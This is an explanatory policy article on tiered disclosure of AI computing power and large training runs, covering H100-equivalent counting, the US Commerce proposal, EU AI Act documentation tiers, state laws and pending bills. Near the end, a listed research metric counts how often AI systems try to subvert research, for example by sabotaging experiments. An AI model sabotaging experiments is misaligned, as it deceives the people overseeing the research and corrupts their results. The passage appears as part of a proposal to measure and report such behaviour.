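# Tiered disclosure of AI computing power and large training runs

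## Compute, the firms that hold it, and the ways of disclosing it

Tiered disclosure of AI compute is a form of regulation in which firms report their computing power and largest training runs to a government, and different audiences receive different levels of detail at different times. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, together with the chips that supply it. A training run is the process in which a model learns from data, and the total compute it uses can be measured. For example, a regulator might see every firm's exact figures within weeks, while the public sees only an industry-wide total, or sees each firm's figure two years later.

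The reporting part of tiered disclosure goes back at least to 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, named registration and reporting as one of three building blocks for regulating the most capable models, alongside safety standards and a means of enforcing them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed more specifically that developers notify the government before a frontier training run and that firms report large data centres and large cloud jobs for foreign customers. In both proposals, the government receives the information. A tiered regime also has to settle who else may see it and when.

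### Why compute makes a reporting target

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the standard case for governing AI through computing power. Training data, algorithms and finished models are files or ideas that anyone who obtains them can copy at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object that only one firm can use at a time, and whoever holds it can exclude others. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. A few companies also dominate the main steps of the chip supply chain. The most useful property for a reporting rule is probably that chips can be counted and each model of chip has a known speed, so a firm can report its computing power as a number.

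Firms use different chips, so figures for their computing power need a common unit. This is usually the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing speed. In *AI Chip Owners*, the research organisation Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because a chip's actual usefulness depends on the work it is doing, and peak speed captures only part of that, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

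Compute is also expensive. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* describes a site in Texas with an estimated 253,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $9.9 billion, or about $39,000 per H100-equivalent. Spending on that scale leaves evidence, and Epoch AI reconstructed the site's history from satellite images, earnings calls and filings with the Texas building regulator. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* uses similar methods to cover 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

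Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A disclosure rule for chip owners could therefore cover most of this compute with a few filings.

A filing would mostly add names and precision to what outsiders can already work out. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, imagery may not make clear who owns a site's chips or who uses them. Developers seldom disclose which chips they have, so estimates of their total compute rely on power figures, spending and some guesswork. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.58 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. A range that wide is of little use to a regulator deciding whether a firm is above a threshold.

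Compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and it does not directly measure danger. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a very large amount of training compute only as a first filter for finding models that might be dangerous, because better data and algorithms can produce the same performance with less compute. They also cited a narrow drug-discovery system that produced over 40,000 candidates when researchers used it to search for toxic molecules. A legislature's reporting threshold for frontier models (the training-run size above which a firm must report) would be unlikely to catch such a system. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are similarly cautious in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where they describe the size of a training run as "sometimes" a proxy for risk.

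A firm's stock of chips is a less direct indicator of danger than its training runs, since chips have other uses. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving customers. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than the final training of models. A count of chips doesn't show how a firm divides its compute among these uses, which is called its compute allocation. A count is therefore good evidence of which firms a regulator should talk to, but weak evidence of what those firms have built.

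### The four parties to one training run

Up to four companies can be said to have the same AI chips: the data-centre operator, which runs the building, its power and its cooling; the chip owner; the cloud tenant, which rents the chips and may rent them on to someone else; and the model developer, which trains the model on them. One company can fill all four roles, but this is unusual among the leading developers. Epoch AI counts xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, as the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs.

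At the Denton site, Core Scientific is converting its former bitcoin-mining buildings, CoreWeave owns the chips, and OpenAI is the likely user. Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025), which relies on unnamed sources, describes another arrangement, in which CoreWeave supplies capacity to Google's cloud business, which then sells it to OpenAI. Together, the two arrangements would form a chain of four firms, from Core Scientific to CoreWeave to Google to OpenAI. This chain is an illustration and does not describe any particular run, but each link is a kind of contract that these firms sign.

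| Party | Firm in the illustration | What it knows at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | Core Scientific | How much electricity the site draws |
| Chip owner | CoreWeave | How many chips there are, and of what type |
| Cloud tenant | Google's cloud business | How much capacity it rents, and to whom it resells it |
| Model developer | OpenAI | What the chips are training, and how large the run is |

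Chains like this are common enough that anyone designing a disclosure regime should treat them as normal. CoreWeave had 49 data centres in March 2026 and leased essentially all of them, according to *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter measuredai (2026). In 2024 Microsoft and Oracle agreed to extend Microsoft's cloud with Oracle's to give OpenAI more capacity for training, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI to use OCI for AI training*.

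Firms' roles at the same site can also change. In July 2025 OpenAI was a partner in the plan for a large site at Narvik in Norway. By April 2026 the cloud company Nscale owned the site and planned to install more than 30,000 new Nvidia chips for Microsoft to rent from 2027. OpenAI told ITPro that it would get its compute in Norway through Microsoft (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, 2026). A public register of tenants would now list Microsoft at Narvik, and a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI no longer planned to use compute in Norway.

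For reporting purposes, a firm's compute holding is all the AI chips it owns or has a contractual right to use, across every site. Under that definition, the same Denton chips can appear in several firms' holdings, so a rule has to specify whose report counts. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one task. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one cluster, which is one reason they recommend tracking chips rather than buildings. A list of individual sites would also obscure the large total holding of a firm with twenty mid-sized sites.

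### From a number of chips to the size of a run

Every compute rule uses two quantities that are easy to confuse because both involve FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A cluster's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second, while a training run's size is a total, measured in FLOP. Multiplying speed by time gives the total, just as multiplying a car's speed by hours driven gives distance.

A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second makes a convenient example. The number of chips it needs depends on precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Epoch AI puts Denton's 253,000 H100-equivalents at 5.00 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which works out at 1.98 × 10^15 for each H100. In 16-bit arithmetic an H100 runs at half that speed, about 0.99 × 10^15. Hence:

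- at 16-bit precision, 10^20 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 101,000 H100s;
- at 8-bit precision, 10^20 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 50,600 H100s.

A rule that sets a speed threshold without specifying a precision is ambiguous by a factor of two. A firm with 60,000 H100s would be over a threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision and well under it at 16-bit.

Chips never sustain their peak speed in training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that they do achieve. If it is 40%, the time that the cluster needs for a run of 10^26 FLOP is

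10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days.

The 40% utilisation is an assumption; the answer would be 39 days at 30% and 23 days at 50%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives two legal thresholds for comparison. A 2023 US executive order, which has since lapsed, set a cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, combined with a networking condition. In the EU, a run of 10^25 FLOP triggers extra duties. The example cluster would pass the EU figure in about three days.

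A firm's reported chip holdings can be checked against its reported training runs, because the number of chips limits how much computation it can do in a given time. For example, a firm might report that it holds only 20,000 H100s and that it completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, those chips would have needed about 146 days, so either one of the reports is wrong or the firm used somebody else's chips.

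A fixed threshold also loses its meaning quickly. On the same assumptions, the Denton site alone could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. All of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, could do it in around 40 hours if it all worked on one task, but in practice it could not, with half of it serving customers. Belfield argued that compute-based rules would be a light burden because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. That holds if the threshold for "frontier" rises with the largest runs, but if it stays fixed, more runs by more firms will cross it.

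### Who sees the fact, whose name is on it, and when it comes out

Once a firm reports a number, the designer of the disclosure regime has three choices: who can see it, whether to name the firm, and when to release it. The audience can be the regulator alone, a wider set of public bodies, or everyone.

The audience for a disclosure, at least, should be treated separately from its content, though people tend to treat "confidential" and "public" as the only options. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should disclose about the models they use in-house. The list is intended for both public documents and the private periodic reports that come with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

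A single made-up fact makes the point for all three choices. Firm A had a total holding of 1.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 December.

| Who sees it | Is Firm A's name attached? | When is it released? | Usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Yes | January | Named disclosure |
| Regulator only | Yes | January | Confidential filing |
| Everyone | No, the figure is part of a total for eight firms | January | Aggregate disclosure |
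| Everyone | Yes | Two years later | Delayed disclosure |

Each of the other arrangements differs from named disclosure in only one of three settings. A confidential filing restricts the audience, an aggregate removes the name, and delayed disclosure moves the date. These changes can be combined, as in an industry total that only a parliamentary committee receives, or one that the regulator publishes after a year's delay. A tiered regime uses several of these arrangements at once, all based on the same filings.

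Two of these forms of disclosure already have rough counterparts that no rule requires. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its capacity over time, with about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. This is named disclosure, but power capacity is a less precise measure than a chip count, so when Epoch AI converts the 1.9 gigawatts into H100-equivalents, the 90% range is 1.25 to 2.19 million. The 71% share for the five largest owners resembles aggregate disclosure because it gives no single firm's number, but it comes from outside estimates, not filings.

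The three choices are independent in principle, but disclosing too much is harder to correct than disclosing too little. A regulator can later publish what it now holds in confidence, or break down a total if the detail turns out to matter, but it cannot take back a figure it has published under a firm's name. This gives it some reason to start with narrower disclosure wherever the harm from disclosure is still uncertain, though not a reason to keep disclosure narrow.

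No known jurisdiction runs a full tiered regime for compute holdings. Ansari finds that the American, European and British approaches have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check, and that the British approach is voluntary. Evidence on how a tiered regime would work therefore has to come from partial rules, untried proposals, and financial regulation, where supervisors have long had to decide which of a firm's positions the market may see and how soon.

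## Reporting rules tried or in force

The US Department of Commerce proposed in 2024 to require firms to report their largest clusters and training runs every quarter, but the government dropped the plan before it took effect. The EU's AI Act requires developers to record how much compute they used for training, though the European Commission usually sees the figures only if it asks for them. Newer laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois seem to use compute only to decide whom they cover.

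### The American attempt, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Secretary of Commerce, in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broad, very large models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. These companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected the training and the weights, and how the model did in red-team tests, where testers look for dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including a cloud company that had never trained a model, also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

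The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department gave the task of collecting the information to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already surveyed defence suppliers under the act. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. According to BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the survey was a pilot for a permanent requirement.

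BIS published its proposal for that requirement in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. A person or company would have had to notify BIS if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with its machines connected by data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

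The proposal settled some counting problems. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and firms must ignore sparsity, a chip feature that raises the advertised speed by skipping zeros. But the proposal did not specify a precision, so the cluster threshold could mean about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit or half as many at 8-bit.

The cluster threshold is also a poor guide to a firm's total holding. A firm with twenty separate sites of 40,000 H100s each would have 800,000 chips but no reportable cluster on either reading, as long as no fast network joined the sites. BIS would have learned about that firm only through its training runs.

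#### How the quarterly notices would have worked

Notices were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and each had to list activities planned for the following six months. Suppose a developer decides in March to start a run of just over 10^26 operations on 1 September. It has to include the run in its April notice, which covers plans up to 15 October. BIS then sends detailed questions, and the developer has 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS says the answers are incomplete, the developer has 14 days to resubmit them, and seven days to answer any request for clarification. BIS learns of the run four and a half months before it starts and could have the details by late spring, although the proposal set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

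Suppose the developer decides on 20 July but keeps the same start date. It has already filed its July notice, and the next is due on 15 October. A run of this size takes the example cluster of 10^20 operations per second about 29 days, so the training would finish two weeks before BIS heard of it. A six-month look-ahead gives early warning only when firms plan their runs early. Also requiring notice within a few days of a decision to train would close most of this gap.

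After reporting an activity, a firm with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. These nil returns take little work to file, and they let a regulator distinguish a firm with no large runs from one that has stopped filing.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The range is oddly wide, given that BIS had surveyed the leading developers earlier in the year, and the notice includes none of their answers. BIS may not have known how many companies qualified, or it may have preferred not to say. It estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter, which is very little for firms that can afford such clusters.

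The proposed regulation covered compute holdings less fully than the order behind it. The order called for reports of each cluster's location and total computing power. Under the proposed regulation, acquiring a cluster was a reason to notify BIS, but the listed topics for the follow-up questions repeated only the order's items on models: training activities, weights, red-team results and other safety information. BIS could still have asked about location and computing power, since the list was not exhaustive. Making them standard fields in a final rule would have been better, because BIS could then have compared answers across firms and quarters.

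#### One audience, and no publication

Every filing would have been confidential. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act prohibits publishing or disclosing the information unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. BIS described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for comments on how to collect and store it, and industry groups responded. The proposal had only one tier of disclosure and did not provide for publishing a total or releasing old figures later.

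President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never issued a final rule. The United States has therefore run one survey, whose results are not public, and has never tried quarterly compute reporting. The proposal is still useful as a detailed draft, but it can't show whether firms would have filed accurately or whether BIS would have used the filings well. Its history also shows that a new president can immediately end a reporting duty that depends on an executive order.

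### What replaced the order

Nothing has replaced the compute reporting. The nearest successor is Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, which covers government access to new models. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, it directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers submit models for evaluation. If the government designates a model as a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was complete.

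The order breaks sharply from 2023 in how it selects models. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability and use it to set the threshold for a covered model. The benchmark measures the danger that worries the government more directly than a count of operations does. But while a developer can work out from its own records whether a run exceeds 10^26 operations, it has to approach the government to find out whether a model meets the classified threshold, and the order leaves that choice to the developer. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, points out that the text expressly rules out any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

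A second voluntary arrangement followed on 29 September 2026, when the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, and outside audits and evaluations. In December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed with the administration to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. None of these reported commitments involves telling the government how much compute a company has.

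Mandatory reporting may return in some form. On 4 October, President Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said that it is considering mandatory reporting for AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the subjects in the task force's reported charter as security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. These are all incidents, and a regulator that receives only incident reports has no list of the firms that should be sending them. A compute register would supply that list.

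As of September 2026, federal law imposed no general duty on AI developers to disclose even dangerous model behaviour, according to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but that rule protects shareholders and applies to any industry.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model qualifies, so it will normally contain a compute figure or estimate. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting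 the threshold. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes the result of a successful argument as a waiver.

The two-week deadline avoids the gap in the American timetable. A firm that books the 10^20 cluster for a month knows before it starts that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP on about the third day. Its deadline depends on when it knew, so the run can't fall between two reporting dates. The drawback is that the Commission receives notices about models but no regular reports on chips. A company could double the number of chips it holds without having to notify the Commission, as long as it trained no new model above the threshold.

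#### What developers record, and who can see it

Annex XI of the act lists the technical documentation that providers must keep, including the computational resources used for training (the act gives the number of floating point operations as an example), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must keep this documentation up to date and, on request, supply it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities. Providers should therefore have compute figures for every covered model, but officials may not see them for years.

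The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns the list into a standard form. Signing is voluntary but gives providers a recognised way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta declined and, according to Kodama and Chen, must show compliance by other adequate means. The code's Model Documentation Form marks each field with its intended recipients: the AI Office, national authorities, or downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own products).

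Downstream providers receive what they need to use the model, such as its input and output types, its licence and its acceptable uses. They receive no figure for training compute. The form asks for that figure to two significant figures for the AI Office, and only to the nearest order of magnitude for national authorities. Take a model trained with 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP:

| Recipient | What it learns about training compute | When |
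|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP | On request |
| National authority | About 10^26 FLOP | On request |
| Downstream provider | Nothing | – |
| Public | Nothing | – |

This is the clearest example in current law of tiering a compute figure. It also shows that disclosure can vary by precision, in addition to audience, name and date, because the same named figure can be given more precisely to one audience than to another. From the rounded figure, a national authority can see that the model is well above the EU threshold, but it can't compare the developer closely with its rivals. A leak of the rounded figure would also do less damage than a leak of the exact one.

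Article 78 of the act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to keep the information they obtain confidential, and it specifically protects trade secrets and intellectual property. Authorities must also request only data that is strictly necessary and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion protects firms but complicates delayed disclosure, because a regulator that plans to publish a figure after two years has to keep it until then and would probably need an explicit legal basis for doing so.

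#### The public list, and the Commission's first requests

The act provides for one public tier, a list of models with systemic risk. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish the list and keep it up to date, while protecting confidential business information. For most models, the public could infer from a listing that training used more than 10^25 FLOP, but not how much more. The Commission does not appear to have published the list by early December 2026, sixteen months after the obligations took effect. It could enforce those obligations only from 2 August 2026, which may explain some of the delay.

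The Commission first used those powers on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content received questions about those summaries and about copyright. A press report, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), instead connects the figure of more than 30 companies with safety and security measures, and describes some of the companies as Chinese. Mondaq's account is more specific and probably more reliable. The requests did not imply that any company had broken the law. By October the Commission was reviewing the replies.

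None of these accounts mentions questions about compute, but Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers must keep, including the Annex XI figures. It can impose fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The law allowing the Commission to request compute figures is in force, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

The requests also show how hard it is to keep names confidential. At first the Commission gave the number of firms it had contacted but not their names. By October, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests about attacks by AI systems. There are so few frontier developers that an unnamed recipient is easy to guess even without a leak.

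### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has tiered requirements, but they concern risk. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 FLOP. Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" developers and have heavier duties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims.

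The law sends different material to different audiences:

- **The public** can read each large developer's safety framework, which the developer must post on its website and then follow. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but has to justify the redactions.
- **The state's Office of Emergency Services** receives confidential summaries of the risks that developers find in using their own models internally, normally every three months. It also receives reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
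- **The legislature and the governor** receive an annual report from the same office, starting in 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

SB 53 thus combines named disclosure, confidential filing and aggregate disclosure in one statute. A legislature could apply the same structure to compute with few changes, by adding a developer's total computing power and training compute to the quarterly summary. The law does not currently require a developer to report either figure. Compute matters only when a developer works out whether the law applies to it. If a firm publishes a framework because the law requires one, outsiders learn that it has crossed 10^26 FLOP but nothing more about its compute.

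New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar to SB 53 in most respects. Kodama and Chen note that it shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and requires more detailed frameworks. As amended, it also requires large developers to register with a new state office by filing a statement that covers the company's ownership. This doesn't give the state compute figures, but it is useful groundwork for compute reporting. Registration provides a list of covered firms and a contact at each, and the ownership statement helps a regulator identify which subsidiaries to include when adding up a group's compute holdings.

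Singer and colleagues also trace Illinois's SB 315 to California's example. Its distinctive addition is an outside audit. An auditor inside a developer could check training logs and cloud invoices much more easily than a state office could. But the audit tests compliance with the law's duties, which do not appear to include reporting compute. On this evidence, none of the three states learns from its filings how many chips any developer has.

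### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no frontier AI reporting law by early December 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts new attempts, but also resistance from President Trump to anything that might slow the industry.

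*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies.

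The SAFE draft has the most direct bearing on compute. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most measurable of those inputs. The agency could hardly enforce a limit on it without each company's figures, so it would probably run a compute reporting system even if the statute did not describe one. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so such reports would not begin before mid-2028 even if the draft passed quickly.

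The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, uses compute as a trigger but measures it in money. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At an assumed $2.50 per H100-hour, $100 million buys 40 million hours. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, that is

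40 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 0.4 × (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP,

which falls between the European and American thresholds. The equivalent in FLOP would rise as computing gets cheaper, so the trigger partly updates itself, but firms and regulators would have to agree on what counts as the cloud price. The bill's reports concern incidents, which operators would have to send to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

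Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework behind it, which would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a heavily funded laboratory with almost no sales, which would face only the lighter duties under SB 53's revenue test. The draft lists reports on safety plans, new models and incidents, but not on compute.

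H.R. 9183, an environmental bill, would reveal more about compute to the public than any other bill. It would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The reports would be public except for confidential commercial information. (The EU already runs a database of data-centre energy use.) Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, 1.74 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts, imply that 50 megawatts powers about 46,000 H100-equivalents. That is close to the 8-bit reading of the 2024 Commerce threshold, so the two rules would cover many of the same large sites. If the reports included electricity use, outsiders could estimate the number of chips at a site, but not tell who was renting them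 or what they were training. Operators would have an obvious reason to claim that their power figures were confidential.

The table covers the American rules and bills most relevant to compute, along with the EU and state laws, as of early December 2026.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Content | Audience | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce survey, carried out in 2024 | BIS identifies the firm as developing or planning a dual-use foundation model | Answers to the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 | Federal government | Once, from January 2024 |
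| Commerce rule, proposed in 2024 and never final | Run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 operations per second with networking above 300 Gbit/s | Planned runs and clusters, then answers on security, weights and tests | Federal government | Quarterly, looking six months ahead; answers in 30 days |
| Executive Order 14409 framework, voluntary | Classified benchmark of cyber capability | Access to the model; no compute report | Federal government, then trusted partners | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access |
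| EU AI Act notification, in force | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Evidence that the model qualifies | Commission; the public list would name the model | Within two weeks |
| EU AI Act documentation, in force | General-purpose AI model, with some exemptions for open-source models | Training compute, training time and energy, among other items | AI Office and national authorities; downstream providers get no training-compute figure | Authorities on request |
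| California SB 53, in force | Training at 10^26 FLOP or more; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, risk summaries and incidents; no compute figure | Public, state office, or both through an anonymised report | Summaries quarterly; incidents in 15 days or 24 hours; state report yearly |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Framework, incidents, registration and ownership; no compute figure | Public and state office | Incidents in 72 hours |
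| Illinois SB 315, state law | Frontier developers | Framework and outside audit; apparently no compute figure | Varies by document | Set by the statute |
| H.R. 9917, pending | Over $100 million in training compute, plus $500 million revenue for operators offering the system to others | Incidents | Department of Homeland Security | Within 15 days |
| H.R. 9183, pending | AI data centre above 50 megawatts | Environmental impacts | Environmental Protection Agency and public | Yearly |

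## Deciding what regulators need to see

It is safer for a regulator to start from what it intends to do and ask developers only for the data it needs to do that. Each extra item about chips or training runs can leak, and officials have to be able to make sense of it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) names three broad goals for reporting: awareness of risks, safer practices among developers, and enough visibility for policymakers to act. Those goals are too general to settle which fields belong on a form, so six narrower purposes are more useful: getting warning before a large run, enforcing a threshold, finding unreported capacity, protecting sites and model weights, responding to an incident, and tracking how far AI is automating AI research.

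### The least data for each purpose

For advance warning, the people who test models and the officials who defend against cyberattacks need to know only who is training a model, roughly how large the run is, and when it will finish. They can tolerate a compute estimate that is off by a factor of two, but an end date that is off by two months could leave testers with no model to test. One notice per run is enough, with an update if the dates slip.

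To enforce a threshold, a regulator needs the actual number of operations, and it needs a more precise number when the run is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a run reported at 5 × 10^26 is over it however the developer rounded the figure, but a run reported at 9 × 10^25 with a 20% margin of error could be on either side. The regulator could therefore ask for two significant figures and the counting method when a run is within about a factor of two of the threshold, and accept one significant figure otherwise.

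Finding unreported capacity is much more demanding. The regulator needs chip counts by type and site, ideally from both the owner and the tenant, so that it can compare them. The counts have to be close to exact, because a small fraction of a very large holding is still a large cluster. Take a firm with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, the estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. If the regulator can't account for 5% of them, that leaves 87,000. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the missing chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in

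10^26 ÷ (87,000 × 0.4 × 0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 2.9 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 34 days.

Even rounding the firm's total to 1.7 million would hide 40,000 H100-equivalents, which could do the same run in 73 days. The counts also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled during 2025, growing by about a third every quarter, so with an annual count, most of a year's new chips would go uncounted for months.

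To protect sites and weights, a security agency needs to know which buildings hold the weights of important models and how well the developer guards them. It does not need to know whether a building has 200,000 chips or 210,000. Kolt and colleagues suggest that different government bodies could receive different types of information. Security information is a good candidate for separate treatment because a list of sites and their defences would be as useful to an attacker as to the agency.

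To respond to an incident, officials need exact information assembled beforehand. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let senior officials order an immediate halt to a model's development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts. Under either proposal, officials would need to know quickly which clusters run the model, who operates them and whom to call. If they had to start by asking which companies rent which chips, they could lose much of the 72 hours. Each developer could keep this information and hand it over on demand, so the government would not need a permanent record of where every frontier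 model runs.

The remaining purpose, tracking the automation of AI research, requires data on how firms use their compute. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics and pick out four as promising for confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals:

- how far companies involve AI in high-stakes research decisions;
- how often AI systems try to subvert research, for example by sabotaging experiments;
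- how a company distributes its compute among research activities;
- what share of its research spending goes on compute, which they call the capital share.

As AI systems take over research tasks, companies will probably use more compute to run models internally and spend more on compute relative to salaries. Neither change proves automation. For example, higher chip prices would also raise spending on compute relative to salaries, and Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together for this sort of reason. Because regulators are looking for a trend, they need consistent definitions more than precise figures.

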